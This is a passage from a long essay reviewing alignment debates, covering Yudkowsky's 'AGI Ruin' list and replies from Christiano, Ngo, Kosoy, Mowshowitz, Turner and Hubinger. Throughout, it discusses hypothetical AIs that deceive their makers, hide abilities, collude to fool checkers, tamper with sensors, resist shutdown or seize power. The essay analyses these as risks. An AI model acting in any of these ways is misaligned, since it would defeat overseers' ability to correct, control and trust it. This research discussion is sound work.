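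Yudkowsky made the indirect argument that people who don't know what two skills have in common will underestimate how closely they are linked, so Ngo should expect to be making this mistake. Ngo replied that ignorance can also produce the opposite mistake, because people who don't know how different abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be too quick to assume that any thinking being must both see and hear. If the bias can run either way, the indirect argument does little to show that Ngo was underestimating the link.

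Item 22 of the list claims that intelligence has a simple core, but it leaves out this exchange and doesn't explain the core. The explanation appears to be missing from the conversation too. Yudkowsky tried to give one in his first session with Ngo, but said he had never managed to. He also deliberately withheld some of his thinking. When Ngo asked how AGI might arise, Yudkowsky said he was reluctant to speculate further, and that anyone really clever would keep quiet as well.

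The talk included some evidence that the list lacks. Ngo described an AI trained only on scientific tasks lasting a few hours or days, which would forget what it was doing if it ran for a week. Yudkowsky thought such limits were a sensible precaution but not a reliable one. He recalled a language model that had learned to attend to about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then coped with about 4,000. The tenfold increase didn't surprise Ngo, and Yudkowsky said that after seeing it he wouldn't be surprised by a hundredfold one. Both argued from a measured result, which is rare in this part of the debate.

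Christiano had also objected in 2019 to the analogy with human evolution. He thought that if people tried, they could breed animals somewhat smarter than humans that were also friendly and docile. Breeders can select for temperament on purpose, whereas natural selection had no aim of making humans care about spreading their genes. In item 15, Yudkowsky answers people who think training works differently from natural selection. He doesn't mention breeding there or in the other items that rely on evolution.

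Yudkowsky was also more willing to concede points in conversation. In a later session, he and Ngo discussed GPT-3, which does well at many tasks by memorising shallow patterns. Yudkowsky said this was some evidence for the views of Amodei and Christiano over his own. In October 2021, he posted a link to what he called "an iota of evidence" for Christiano. His list in *AGI Ruin* contains a general admission that some of his analysis must be mistaken, but no specific evidence for opposing views. Readers who knew only *AGI Ruin* would have thought him less responsive to evidence than he had been a few months earlier.

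### What Ngo did with his readers' objections

Unlike Yudkowsky, who had already posted his list when the comments began, Ngo could revise his report after people had argued with him about it. But several objections changed the public version little. One reader asked why modern machine learning makes the older ideas less relevant, and Ngo still doesn't explain this in his introduction.

The question about the Riemann hypothesis got a full answer in the comments, but readers who knew the old example had to look for it there. Ngo also partly disavowed the term "large-scale" in the comments, but his second premise still includes it.

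Despite the objections to his argument about self-improvement, he kept its hopeful conclusion in the text and the word "safety" in the title.

When an objection persuades an author, the sentence it concerned usually disappears, and readers of the finished text never learn that anyone objected. The surviving disagreements are therefore the easiest to find, so these four cases don't show that Ngo ignored his critics.

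In his 2022 interview with Filan, he addressed some of the questions he had left open. He largely deferred to a forecast by Cotra for the date of AGI. He remembered its median as about 2045 or 2050, but he was very unsure and did not want to rule out much earlier dates. He also expected a noticeable build-up before AGI, perhaps lasting no more than a couple of years. He didn't think people could safely wait for the build-up before preparing, because they had needed months or years to adjust their thinking even to the coronavirus.

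Ngo was also clearer about the collective AGI that had puzzled Rohin Shah. He said that having many copies probably makes little difference to the alignment problem, because each copy will be as aligned or misaligned as the original. The copies do affect how AGI would spread through the world and how fast things would change. He advised researchers to solve the problem for a single system first and not to count on many AIs to keep one another in check.

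## Paul Christiano's reply: what a close interlocutor accepted and rejected

Paul Christiano answered Yudkowsky's list on 19 June 2022, two weeks after it appeared. His post, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements and ends by assessing how Yudkowsky argues. He warns that he mostly states the disagreements without arguing for them.

Christiano was unusually familiar with the arguments Yudkowsky made in conversation. He had argued with him on Arbital, and again in the chats that Ngo and Yudkowsky began in September 2021. His post responds to those conversations as much as to the written list. It cites only four items by number (11, 13, 35 and 41), and many of the disagreements begin with something Yudkowsky "often" says or seems to expect. For example, Christiano disputes that AIs will improve themselves extremely fast before they can do superhuman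 work in other fields, including alignment research. Yudkowsky doesn't state this outright in the list. Christiano infers that he believes it, and adds that if he doesn't, Yudkowsky's account of the problem humans have to solve looks wrong.

### Where they agree

Christiano's agreements are substantial. He thinks there is a good chance that powerful AIs will deliberately and permanently take power from humanity, quite possibly in an abrupt coup, and he complains that people keep reducing this to more mundane scenarios. He expects that once AI has a large effect on the world, the world will become unrecognisable within years, and possibly months. He also thinks an agreement not to build powerful AI would need the kind of cooperation between states that has often failed even when the stakes were clear. In 2019 he thought humanity had about a 50% chance of rising to such a challenge, but he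 lowered his estimate after the response to COVID.

He also accepts much of the technical core. He thinks there is probably no reward formula that people would be happy for an arbitrarily clever AI to maximise, which is close to items 18 and 20. He agrees with item 16 that training an AI on a reward doesn't generally make it want the reward. He adds that above some level of ability, AIs with a very wide range of motives would all score well in training, because scoring well keeps them in a position of influence. An AI that wanted paperclips could then have the same training record as one that wanted to help people.

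Christiano also agrees with a claim similar to item 21, that an AI learns how the world works more reliably than it learns to be nice. If developers train an AI to imitate examples of kind behaviour, he expects it to eventually learn to predict whatever process produced the examples, mistakes included, rather than become kind.

Christiano also shares some of Yudkowsky's low opinion of the field because he thinks many alignment projects avoid the key difficulties. Researchers in other fields usually choose problems that look just within reach, but people chose alignment because it mattered, and nobody has checked that it can be solved.

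The two differ greatly in confidence. In the comments, Christiano put his risk of humanity losing control in this way at "more like 20% than 99.99%", with extinction a little less likely. Yudkowsky prefers to use the log odds of survival. A 20% risk means odds of four to one in favour of survival, and a 99.99% risk means odds of about one to ten thousand, so the two are roughly 15 doublings apart. One reader, who had closely followed the years of public argument, had still been able to guess only that Christiano's number would be anywhere from 30% to 90%. The reader was relieved to see it, and knew several people whom Yudkowsky's recent posts had left feeling quite low.

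### What people can learn before the critical try

Christiano accepts item 3, that people must get alignment right the first time they run an AI able to kill everyone. He objects that Yudkowsky often shifts from this to a different claim, that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. The difference is large. Suppose ten independent things have to go right on the critical try. If each has a 50 per cent chance, the chance of success is about one in a thousand. If earlier experiments raise each chance to 95 per cent, the chance of success is about 60 per cent, even though people still get only one try.

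The charge is unfair to item 3 itself, where Yudkowsky says that people can gather "all sorts of information beforehand" from weaker systems. If there is a slide, it happens across several items. Yudkowsky establishes in item 3 that there is one try, gives reasons in items 10 to 15 why earlier lessons might not carry over, and then treats failure as close to certain in the list as a whole. Those reasons justify worry about the lessons, but they don't show that the lessons will be nearly worthless.

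Christiano thinks researchers have plenty to work on in the meantime, including toy models of alignment failures, standards for interpretability that nobody can yet meet, and open theoretical questions. But they lack pressure to solve alignment. A firm whose bridges fall down has to find out why, whereas an AI company can sell a valuable product without having solved alignment. He concludes that this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions, but not so much harder scientifically.

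He also rejects item 12's suggestion that, under present training methods, good behaviour would have to survive one drastic leap in intelligence. Developers would keep training the system as it gradually became cleverer. A commenter accepted this but thought the dangerous shift was from cooperation to betrayal. An AI would betray its developers only when confident of winning, so they would have no real betrayals to train against. This objection doesn't depend on how fast AI progresses, and it is very close to Yudkowsky's item 14.

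In December 2023, Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, reviewed Christiano's post for LessWrong and placed Yudkowsky among people who hope to solve the problem on paper. Yudkowsky responded that he didn't expect paper solutions to work either, and that guessing the answer was impossibly hard "even with some safe weak lesser tries". He wanted humanity to back off and make people more intelligent before going on. So he does think safe experiments are possible, but denies that they would be enough. The remaining disagreement is about how much researchers would learn from them, which neither he nor Christiano had a way to measure in 2022.

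### How a dangerous AI would arrive

Yudkowsky's stories of doom tend to feature an AI that can build nanotechnology and defeats everyone all at once. Christiano agrees that this would happen if somebody were magically handed such an AI and failed to align it. But he expects earlier systems to have killed people in "more boring ways" or transformed human research before anyone has such an AI. He writes that the "cinematic universe" of these stories doesn't hold together for him, and that he can't tell whether Yudkowsky has a more realistic picture in mind.

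Christiano thinks Yudkowsky goes wrong partly by imagining AIs that hide their abilities while they wait for a chance to strike. Training constantly rewards work that looks impressive, so it should select against systems that hold back. By the time an AI can design nanotechnology, people will have seen other AIs do something slightly less impressive. Kosoy pointed out that an AI trained in a field with plenty of data and then used in one with little could fail on purpose in the second field, where training has had no opportunity to correct it. Christiano's argument therefore covers only the abilities that developers train and score.

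### Lowering the risk without a pivotal act

Christiano calls the idea of a pivotal act, in item 6, misguided. He thinks aligned AIs could reduce the danger by advancing alignment research, by demonstrating convincingly that unaligned AI is risky, and by using up the "free energy" (something like unclaimed opportunities) that an unaligned AI would need for explosive growth. For example, if aligned AIs have already patched insecure computers and taken the easy profits, an unaligned AI that arrives later has less to exploit.

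No single step in this process has to be decisive. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent in the first year, and better research and defences halve it every year after that. The total risk over all future years is about 19 per cent. If the yearly risk stayed at 10 per cent, the total would reach 96 per cent within three decades. In the first case, most of the danger goes away without anyone performing a pivotal act. But the risk has to fall quickly for this to work. Yudkowsky expects five more groups to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first, which would push the yearly risk up.

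A commenter doubted that people would let aligned AIs use up the free energy, since they might not, for example, trust an AI to secure their nuclear weapons. The best defence against self-replicating machines might be to release other self-replicating machines, which would harm wildlife and cross borders. A defender also might not be good at preventing something that no human wants to do, such as stripping the oxygen from the atmosphere. A hostile AI would not be held back by such concerns and could attack wherever defence was weakest. This is a serious difficulty for the third of Christiano's methods but largely doesn't affect the first two.

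Christiano also objects to pivotal acts on political grounds. He argues that an AI lab strong enough to take away everybody's powerful computers could also dictate a new world order, and that governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be to take over the world in secret and how forcefully states would respond. Restricting computing power through ordinary policy work would require unusual success, but Christiano considers that much more likely than Yudkowsky considers humanity's survival, so he sees little reason to prefer using a dangerous AI.

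Christiano's alternative relies on AIs that help with alignment research, which Ngo had also suggested to Yudkowsky. He expects AIs to make small contributions by suggesting ideas, finding problems with them and proposing changes well before they can double the pace of AI research. Once they can double it, he thinks they will also be able to speed up alignment greatly. Kosoy questioned whether alignment would speed up as much as AI research, because developers can score an AI on whether it makes another AI more capable, but it may be much harder to define a score for progress in alignment. Christiano accepts that faster research would not make the problem go away, but argues that self-improvement increases the work people can get done in the time available, even as it shortens that time.

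### Large projects made of small tasks

In item 11, Yudkowsky argues that an AI trained on safe, cheap tasks has to apply its abilities, and its good behaviour, far beyond them. Christiano instead expects early powerful AIs to train on small tasks with quick feedback, then combine those skills in large collaborative projects that involve many humans at first and become increasingly automated. Similarly, nobody in a car factory needs to be able to build a whole car. He thinks Yudkowsky is not engaging with the kind of system that people are likely to build.

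One commenter, who agreed with almost everything else in the post, thought Christiano had misread the item. The commenter, though not confident, took Yudkowsky to mean that an AI trained on weak tasks either stays too weak to build nanotechnology or has learned the general core of intelligence and will kill people once they ask it to try. Item 11 directly supports the first half, but the core of intelligence appears only in item 22, so a reader has to combine the two items to see the dilemma.

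Christiano's answer still weakens the dilemma somewhat. The dilemma rests on the assumption that a single mind must have the ability to build nanotechnology, and he describes how a large group of AIs could have it collectively instead. He doesn't show that such a group would be any safer than a single AI.

Kosoy doubted that people could divide the work in this way at all. The hope behind such schemes is that human overseers look at one small piece at a time, which gives the AI few chances to fool them. The schemes are modeled on formal proofs, where someone can check each line without understanding the rest, but she argued that most reasoning isn't like that. People experiment, build models to explain the results and then think with those models. A complicated informal argument can require its reader to learn what amounts to a new language, which nobody can do from one small fragment.

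### Checking and imitating

In item 30, Yudkowsky says that no output of an AGI could both save the world and be simple enough for people to check first. Christiano answers that in practical research and development, checking is much, much easier than producing "in virtually every domain". Kosoy, who defends Yudkowsky on many other points, sides with Christiano here. She thinks a foolproof alignment method based on checking would be a major challenge to develop, but that Yudkowsky fails to acknowledge the basic fact that checking is easier than producing.

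Christiano's evidence comes mostly from cooperative work, where engineers who check a colleague's design usually assume that any mistakes are honest. It doesn't settle the matter, because item 30 is about a designer who is trying to fool the checker. Yudkowsky says that people could not be sure of catching even a human as clever as themselves. But the strength of item 30 also depends a good deal on item 6, because in item 30 people must approve one enormous plan before anyone carries it out. If Christiano is right that no such plan is necessary, they could check thousands of modest results separately and test many of them by experiment.

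Item 32, on AIs that learn by imitating human text, caused a clearer misunderstanding. Christiano took Yudkowsky to be fairly confident that imitation would not produce powerful AI. He thought the chance that imitation would be competitive had risen to about 50–50 because of five years of progress in language models. Another reader took the item to claim that imitation fails as a way of making AI safe, and Yudkowsky confirmed that reading in the comments. He said imitation could certainly produce a powerful system, but in the limit that system would pursue its own ends and would have figured out how to imitate people.

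Christiano replied that the important question was when AIs would start only pretending to imitate people. If they became superhuman at research before then, people could use them safely for a while. He argued that in existing language models, the ability to solve problems came from imitation. It was much easier to get a model to solve a problem by having it imitate a person solving one than by setting up a task where it had to solve the problem to predict a person. He counted each stronger model of this kind as weak evidence that the dangerous change would come later, and he asked Yudkowsky when he expected it. The exchange improved on both texts because it turned a general claim about imitation into a question about which of two changes would come first.

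### Studying deception, and setting AIs against each other

Yudkowsky guesses in item 13 that about half of the alignment problems will appear only after AIs have begun to deceive their makers. Christiano thinks this is misleading because researchers can study deception in advance, and because the other problems don't add to the risk in the way the item suggests. He argues that if people fail to solve deception, they die whatever the other problems are, but if they solve it, they can study the later problems too because those are no longer hidden.

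Christiano is right that the hidden problems are not an extra hazard on top of deception. But his argument assumes that people will know when they have solved deception. A system that has stopped deceiving its makers may pass the same tests as one that has become better at it, and researchers who couldn't tell them apart would go on to the later problems with false confidence. Since item 13 also allows for laboratory versions of later problems, he and Yudkowsky again differ mainly about how well such experiments would work.

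In item 35, Yudkowsky argues that people can't play AIs off against each other, because sufficiently advanced ones would make a deal. Christiano replies that realistic proposals don't rely on what the AIs want. Developers would keep training until they had a system that raised compelling objections to another system's plans. If they hid a thousand flaws in a set of designs and rewarded a checker for each one it found, training would steadily change any checker that kept quiet to help the AI that made the designs, whatever deal it had in mind.

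Christiano says he may be misunderstanding item 35, which might be a response to things people say on the internet. But he thinks Yudkowsky conflates the claim that AIs will want to cooperate with the claim that the behaviour developers can train for won't work as a check. Yudkowsky's argument needs both to be true, and moving between them makes it hard to see whether he has established either.

Kosoy pointed out that a checker could compete honestly nearly all the time and behave differently at one critical moment, for example by persuading someone to release a dangerous AI. Training might then correct the fault at once, but too late. The thousand hidden flaws would reveal a checker that colludes regularly, but not one that waits for a flaw that matters. This objection also brings back the problem of the critical try, since training on failures works only if people survive them.

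Christiano also doubts that early AIs could make deals by reading one another's code. He expects them to be so messy that they would have to judge each other by behaviour, as people do. Kosoy disagrees, arguing that developers document many parts of their systems well and that an AI may understand its own workings even when humans don't. Christiano thinks the prediction of such deals reflects Yudkowsky's general habit of identifying something that will matter in the long run and then asserting without evidence that it will matter soon.

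### What one failed attempt proves

Several of Christiano's remaining objections concern how Yudkowsky argues from failure. Item 23 cites MIRI's failure to find a shutdown formula. Christiano considers this weak evidence that corrigibility is unworkable, because very few people had worked on alignment and MIRI probably couldn't solve most of the problems that established research fields solve routinely. He also thinks Yudkowsky is too pessimistic about interpretability, given how little Yudkowsky knows about current work in it.

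More generally, Christiano says, showing that one version of a technique fails doesn't show that every version does, and future researchers will be able to choose which version to use. He accuses Yudkowsky of applying this principle to only one side, by assuming that a hostile AI will find some method nobody has thought of while giving much less credit to humans looking for a way to stop it.

Kosoy answered with an argument she attributed to Yudkowsky. An oversight in a rocket's design is much more likely to make the rocket explode than to save fuel. A good future with AI is also a narrow target, so ignorance should make people more worried. This is a fair reason not to find uncertainty reassuring. But rocket engineers test their engines on the ground before anyone flies, and Christiano is moderately optimistic because he thinks alignment researchers will be able to do the same.

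He also returns to his 2019 comparison of AI training with animal breeding. He suggests that people bred to be friendly and to accept correction would probably keep those traits across the whole range of present human behaviour. If the cleverest of the friendly ones ran the breeding carefully, he adds, it might not fail until abilities were far above human level. The commenter who had questioned his reading of item 11 was unsure what would happen. Kosoy thought people might learn to cheat the breeders' tests, and that breeding friendly humans might be easier than aligning AI, since friendly humans already exist and aligned superhuman AIs don't. Christiano says only that breeding suggests a different and "much more tentative" conclusion than natural selection does.

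### Arguments that were still not public

At the end of his post, Christiano says that Yudkowsky raises many good considerations and backs them with fairly clear reasons, but then makes confident assertions much stronger than those reasons support. He says that in most of the list, Yudkowsky either reasons from first principles or draws controversial conclusions from undisputed facts. He also rejects item 41, on who could have written such a list, and says that his own research group's report on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows covers difficulties just as severe.

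Christiano then wrote that Yudkowsky's arguments "mostly haven't been written down publicly so that they can be examined carefully". He wasn't sure Yudkowsky had the energy to do it, and he urged people who thought the position important to learn the arguments well enough to write them down themselves. This is awkward for anyone who regards the list as the missing written version, because Christiano had argued with Yudkowsky for years and still thought, two weeks after the list appeared, that the public needed one.

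In 2010, Ben Goertzel complained that he could find no systematic statement of the argument. Christiano had 43 numbered items to read, but he complained that they lacked the steps from the considerations to the near-certainty. In his experience, anyone who pursued a key point soon reached details that Yudkowsky could not easily defend to a clever and disinterested audience. If so, the list may have reproduced the conversations fairly accurately, including their gaps.

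Christiano allowed that some of Yudkowsky's confidence might rest on intuition built up over 20 years that he could not put into words. He compared this to mathematicians, who often sense that a theorem is true before they can prove it. But when two mathematicians disagree about a theorem, they settle the matter by looking for a proof. Alternatively, Yudkowsky could demonstrate his intuition by predicting events better than people who lacked it. Christiano repeated his offer to make predictions on any question Yudkowsky thought would be a test. He recalled two of Yudkowsky's earlier predictions that counted against Yudkowsky: that physicists were wrong about the Higgs boson, and that real AI would probably come from a small group and not a large industry.

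He also doubted that Yudkowsky could pass an ideological Turing test, which means describing his opponents' position so well that they would take him for one of them. Christiano was one of those opponents, and his reading of items 32 and 35 suggests that he had similar trouble describing Yudkowsky's position.

Most of the 27 disagreements in Christiano's post are assertions, a fault he complains of in the piece he is answering. He hedges his much more, however, and was willing to change them. He had written that AIs might make human contributions to alignment obsolete while still below human level in many ways. When a commenter called that a very high bar, Christiano agreed he had been wrong and marked the words as retracted.

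### Kosoy's review, and how many people agreed with him

Kosoy traced most of the disagreements to three sources. The first is their old dispute over takeoff speed, in which Christiano expects each advance to spread widely through the economy before the next one builds on it. The second is whether researchers can align AI by improving and scaling up current methods. The third, which she called the "metadebate", is what counts as a good argument and how much anyone should trust an intuition that the person holding it can't explain.

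Kosoy proposed a model of takeoff speed in which both men could be partly right. Christiano had earlier described AI progress with the equation dx/dt = x², in which a quantity's growth rate is proportional to its square. One solution is x = 1/(20 − t), where t is in years. It rises smoothly and becomes infinite in year 20. Kosoy suggested adding a second curve for AI designed to improve itself. This curve starts lower but follows a steeper growth law. Progress at any time is the higher of the two curves.

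As an invented example, suppose the second curve is 0.1/(10 − t). It starts at a fifth of the level of the first and overtakes it just before the end of year nine. At that moment the level of AI doesn't jump, but its rate of improvement becomes ten times as great. Someone following the old curve would have thought there were about 11 years left, when there was only a little more than one. The model shows that steady progress up to a certain date, which Christiano expected to see, wouldn't rule out something much like the sudden takeoff Yudkowsky feared, though it doesn't show that a second curve exists.

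Kosoy counted herself closer to Yudkowsky's side but disagreed with both men on some points. She was quite sympathetic to the charge that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but thought people in Christiano's camp were often overconfident in the opposite direction, though Christiano less so than most. She also wished his post had conveyed that the world was behaving insanely by rushing ahead with a technology it understood so poorly.

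Another contributor to LessWrong's review of the best posts of 2022 wrote that where Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed, most people working on the problem had been closer to Christiano and mostly still were. This is one participant's impression, given without a count, but it fits a LessWrong moderator's reasons for promoting the post to the front of the site when it appeared. The moderator did so partly because Yudkowsky's views did not represent a consensus and had been getting nearly all the attention. The contributor still showed the post to people who had picked up the debate from social media and imagined a single "safety" camp facing a camp of optimists.

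One researcher commented that he had privately written out his own disagreements with the list and was pleased to find how many matched Christiano's. Yudkowsky asked why he had kept them private and said that people who disagreed needed to speak up, especially if they thought they had solutions. Another commenter replied that when a respected figure publishes a long, angry post about how useless everyone else's efforts are, most people conclude that they should keep quiet.

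## Other researchers' replies, and whether anyone else could have written the list

Zvi Mowshowitz went through Yudkowsky's list item by item in *On AGI Ruin* (2022), published on 13 June, six days before Christiano's post. Alex Lawsen's *Thoughts on 'List of Lethalities'* (2022) followed in August, and the alignment researcher Alex Turner set out his disagreements the next January. Evan Hubinger, whose definition of an optimiser Ngo had discussed in his report, instead commented under Yudkowsky's post, naming an earlier text for nearly every technical item. He was answering item 41, in which Yudkowsky takes the lack of any other such list as a sign that nobody else could write one.

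### Two sympathetic readers from outside the field

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter and doesn't work in AI safety, reduced the list to ten claims, the last of which is doom. Of the other nine, he fully accepted five and mostly accepted three. One of the five was that most attempts at AI safety end up making AI more capable, and that the whole effort had so far done more harm than good. This claim isn't in the list, but he thought it followed from the rest.

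Mowshowitz was least convinced by item 4, which claims that five more groups will be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. He argued that one group might find a difficult step that the others can't copy, or might simply be more competent. People have often left a useful idea undiscovered for years, or ignored somebody who was trying to tell them about it. His other objection required knowledge from outside the list. From Yudkowsky's other writings, he thought the short gap depended largely on rivals stealing the code and removing its safeguards, a reason the item doesn't mention. He doubted that the rivals would be competent enough to use what they stole.

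Mowshowitz objected to item 20, where Yudkowsky says that perfectly maximising the rewards people assign would kill them. He imagined an AGI that tells people whatever they will be glad to hear, one answer at a time, with no plan to influence later ratings. It would often give bad advice, as politicians do, but he thought that he or Yudkowsky could probably use it for a pivotal act without killing a billion people, which is all Yudkowsky requires of alignment. This is a good objection to item 20 taken alone, though other items give reasons to expect an AI that does plan ahead.

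Mowshowitz also observed that deception is not an advanced ability, since dogs and cats manage it, so researchers should be able to produce it early in a safe system. This point helps Yudkowsky more than it seems to, because by the reasoning of item 13, the earlier deception appears, the more alignment problems come after it. Mowshowitz expected the worst of these to be ones that nobody is clever enough to imagine beforehand.

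On item 23, Mowshowitz agreed that accepting shutdown is unnatural for a mind that picks its actions by their results. Yet some people do something like it, such as an official who campaigns hard to stay in office but still leaves after losing the vote, because they value the procedure more than winning. Mowshowitz noted that people usually stop respecting the procedure when they expect the consequences to be dire, and he had no doubt that current methods would fail to produce this kind of acceptance in an AGI.

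Lawsen isn't an alignment researcher either, and he tried to record what he thought before adjusting for opinion in the field. He agreed more or less outright with items 4, 7, 10 and 21, which much of the argument depends on. He was more than 50 per cent confident in several others, including item 3, but less confident than Yudkowsky. People often gave him more reasons to be above 50 per cent, where he already was, without making him any more confident. Christiano had made much the same complaint about the gap between Yudkowsky's reasons and his near-certainty.

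Lawsen thought item 26 was the worst he had read so far. In it, Yudkowsky says that finding murderous plans in a medium-strength AI wouldn't help anyone build a safe strong one. Lawsen replied that nobody sensible plans to make such a discovery and then wait for Facebook to build something else. He thought it was ridiculous in 2022 to hope for an agreement to stop making AI more capable, but that it wouldn't be if people had proof that an existing system would try to kill them.

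Like Ngo in the 2021 chats, Lawsen raised the plan of having an aligned AI help with the next stage of the problem. He wasn't confident in it, but he thought items 5 and 7 addressed only a feeble version of it, in which the weaker AI is safe just because it is weak.

### Reward as a tool for shaping a mind

Turner disagreed more fundamentally, rejecting the way Yudkowsky describes training. Yudkowsky asks whether a training target captures what people want, and whether the AI ends up pursuing it. Turner compares a reward to a chisel because each reward changes how the network thinks, and he believes developers should ask what kind of mind all those changes will produce. For example, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The treat helps the dog learn to stand, even though the trainer doesn't care about lifted paws in themselves.

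Items 18 and 20 look less central from this point of view. They describe what would happen if an AI tried as hard as it could to get reward, which matters only if the AI wants reward. Turner pointed out that nobody knows how to make an AI reliably want reward either. Yudkowsky partly agrees, since he says in item 16 that training an AI on a target doesn't instil that target. But he also thinks alignment would be easier if developers could write down a target that exactly captured their wishes. Turner thought this might be true of some training methods, but that nobody had shown it. Ngo had taken a similar view of training targets in 2020.

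Turner also rejected the claim that evolution is the only known case of a training process producing general intelligence with the wrong goals. Every child's brain has a reward system and forms values as it learns, and this has happened billions of times. He considered this learning a better guide to AI than evolution, because a brain, like a neural network, learns through many small adjustments. The comparison is closer, but all those children have much the same reward system, so they are more like many repetitions of one experiment than billions of different ones.

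Turner had used the same comparison in a June 2022 comment on item 19, where Yudkowsky says that no known method makes an AI care about things in the world rather than its own inputs. Turner asked how the human genome does this millions of times a day if it is so hard. He gave the example of physicists, who still love their families after learning that people are made of particles. He thought the genome did this with fairly crude rewards.

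A commenter who mostly agreed with him distinguished between a mind caring about something, about something outside itself, and about one specific thing outside itself. Humans clearly manage the second. They even manage part of the third, because the things they come to value are fairly predictable: a child is more likely to love dogs than door hinges. But no designer chose those values in advance and then instilled them. So the human case leaves open whether anyone can steer the process towards a chosen value, which was also Yudkowsky's answer. Turner was at first unsure why this mattered, then guessed that developers would need to be able to aim for "cooperating with humans" rather than, say, cheese wheels. This seems right to me, and it weakens item 19 without refuting it.

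Turner's theory would also explain why people don't want to maximise their inclusive fitness. Rewards strengthen the thoughts that led to them, so nobody can come to value something they never think about. Our ancestors thought about food and companions but had no concept of inclusive fitness. An AI trained on human writing, by contrast, acquires a concept of helping people. Turner suggested that adding more examples of people helping one another to its training text might make it more likely to form values around that concept.

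Turner answered item 21, on abilities outlasting good intentions, with an example. Suppose developers want an AI that cares about bananas, but it really cares about fruit in general and pretends otherwise. Once it is powerful, it fills the world with fruit, only some of it bananas. He says that no good intention failed to generalise, because the AI never had the goal its developers thought it had. If it really did care about bananas halfway through training, it would have a reason to steer the rest of its training to keep that goal.

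Instrumental convergence, usually a cause for alarm, would then protect a good goal. It would protect a bad one just as well, and Turner didn't claim the argument was conclusive. He still worried mainly that training would instil the wrong values. But he did give a reason why a correct goal might last, a possibility that item 21 doesn't cover.

Turner later wrote a harsher assessment for LessWrong's review of the best posts of 2022. He called the list fundamentally misguided and advised new researchers not to spend much time absorbing its outlook. He suspected that Yudkowsky had fixed his assumptions in the 2000s, before deep learning. The 2013 transcript lends this some support, since Yudkowsky was already making item 21's argument about a machine with hand-written goals. Another contributor replied that Yudkowsky had been much less pessimistic in the 2000s, so he must have changed his mind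 in response to evidence, but in the opposite direction from Turner.

### Where the ideas had appeared before

Hubinger called it "ridiculously unfair" to complain that nobody else had written the list, because anyone who writes an overview chooses from many possible points and no two people would choose the same ones. He was still confident that every core technical idea in it had already appeared in work by himself, Christiano, Ngo or Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI. He traced items 1, 2, 4 and 15 to Ngo's report, and about ten others at least partly to a paper he and several colleagues had written on AIs that learn to pursue goals of their own. He described items 4, 11 and 34 as answers to particular bad plans.

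He then checked himself by drawing three items at random, ending up with 14, 15 and 32 after replacing one that he had counted as an answer to a bad plan. For item 14, he quoted a passage from his own paper saying that a deceptive AI might notice whether it had a good opportunity to turn on its programmers, which is very close to Yudkowsky's point. For item 15, he quoted Ngo on how quickly AI might pass the human level. Another reader objected that Ngo's passage covers only the speed, while Yudkowsky also says that fast progress would break many of the conditions for alignment at once. The same reader thought the match for item 32 was wrong.

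With one clear failure in three, the share of failures in the whole list could be anywhere from about 1 to 90 per cent, so the check does little to confirm or refute Hubinger's claim. For item 32, the one that failed, Hubinger had quoted a passage on whether imitating people could produce a competitive AI. Christiano misread the item in the same way, and Lawsen couldn't tell what it was responding to. In conversation, Yudkowsky would have known which plan he was arguing against and could have said so, but he left it out of the list, and three careful readers had trouble with the item.

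A second commenter agreed that the list contained little unpublished material and thought it was valuable mainly for gathering everything in one short document. This commenter guessed that Yudkowsky's real complaint was that nobody else was discovering new difficulties. On this reading, Hubinger's paper would not count for much with Yudkowsky, because it took an idea already known in conversation as "demons" and made it respectable enough to publish. If so, at least one part of the oral tradition had been published before the list, under another name and in a more academic style. A third commenter defended the list as a much clearer account of how humanity was heading for disaster than any of the works Hubinger had cited.

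Yudkowsky replied that his list was certainly incomplete and issued a challenge to name some of the difficulties he had left out. He offered bonus points for any he hadn't invented himself, remarking that much of the field was really him "wearing various trenchcoats". Hubinger named five off the top of his head. One was that even with perfect tools for looking inside a model, nobody can verify that it is safe without access to the process that trained it, since a deceptive model might have hidden its deception with something like encryption. Another was that a model trained to consider only its next step might still deceive people by cooperating with copies of itself.

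Yudkowsky urged Hubinger to turn his five difficulties into a post and to keep listing more for as long as he could. He added that he had tried to list more central difficulties than those. So Hubinger passed the test as Yudkowsky had set it, and the argument turned to which difficulties are central. Hubinger had already said that this depends on who is writing.

Turner's first response supports Hubinger. He told Yudkowsky that the list had made him think alignment was less difficult than he had believed, because he had braced himself for something worse and was relieved that Yudkowsky had found no new kind of obstacle. So two researchers who knew the subject well found nothing fundamentally new in the technical part of the list, as one would expect if Yudkowsky had mostly written down arguments that people in the field already knew.

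### Comparing the list with the ELK report

Christiano answers item 41 in the last of his 27 disagreements in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He says that Yudkowsky wrote the list mainly to persuade or teach, and that other researchers had no particular reason to make that a priority. He also says that his research group's report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), or getting an AI to reveal what it knows, covers at least ten difficulties of the same kind and severity as the roughly 20 technical ones in Yudkowsky's list. By his count, about half of the ten overlap with Yudkowsky's. He lists all ten in a footnote, so readers can check the comparison.

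The first is that an AI whose goal is defined by its sensor readings can satisfy that goal by tampering with the sensors. A robot that guards a vault and scores well whenever the camera shows gold could hold a photograph of gold in front of the lens. This is Yudkowsky's item 19, where a webcam can show the right things while people outside its view are in danger.

The fourth difficulty matches item 20. If developers train an AI to predict human judgements, it will learn people's mistakes along with their wisdom and repeat those mistakes in situations where they are catastrophic. Christiano's fifth difficulty is that removing the mistakes from the training examples may not solve this. An AI that understands the world already has a model of how people think, and the easiest way for it to predict correct human answers is to reuse that model, which will go wrong as soon as the questions become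 too hard for people. Here the ELK report goes further than Yudkowsky's item 20, which depends on errors in the ratings.

The tenth has no counterpart in the list. Suppose developers favour AIs that answer quickly, hoping that honesty takes less time than inventing a plausible lie. An AI might first search for a method of answering and then use it. If an honest method takes 100 seconds to find and one second to run, while a dishonest one takes 50 seconds to find and five to run, the dishonest one is quicker overall, at 55 seconds against 101. A preference for speed would therefore favour the dishonest method. Hubinger's five omissions include the same difficulty.

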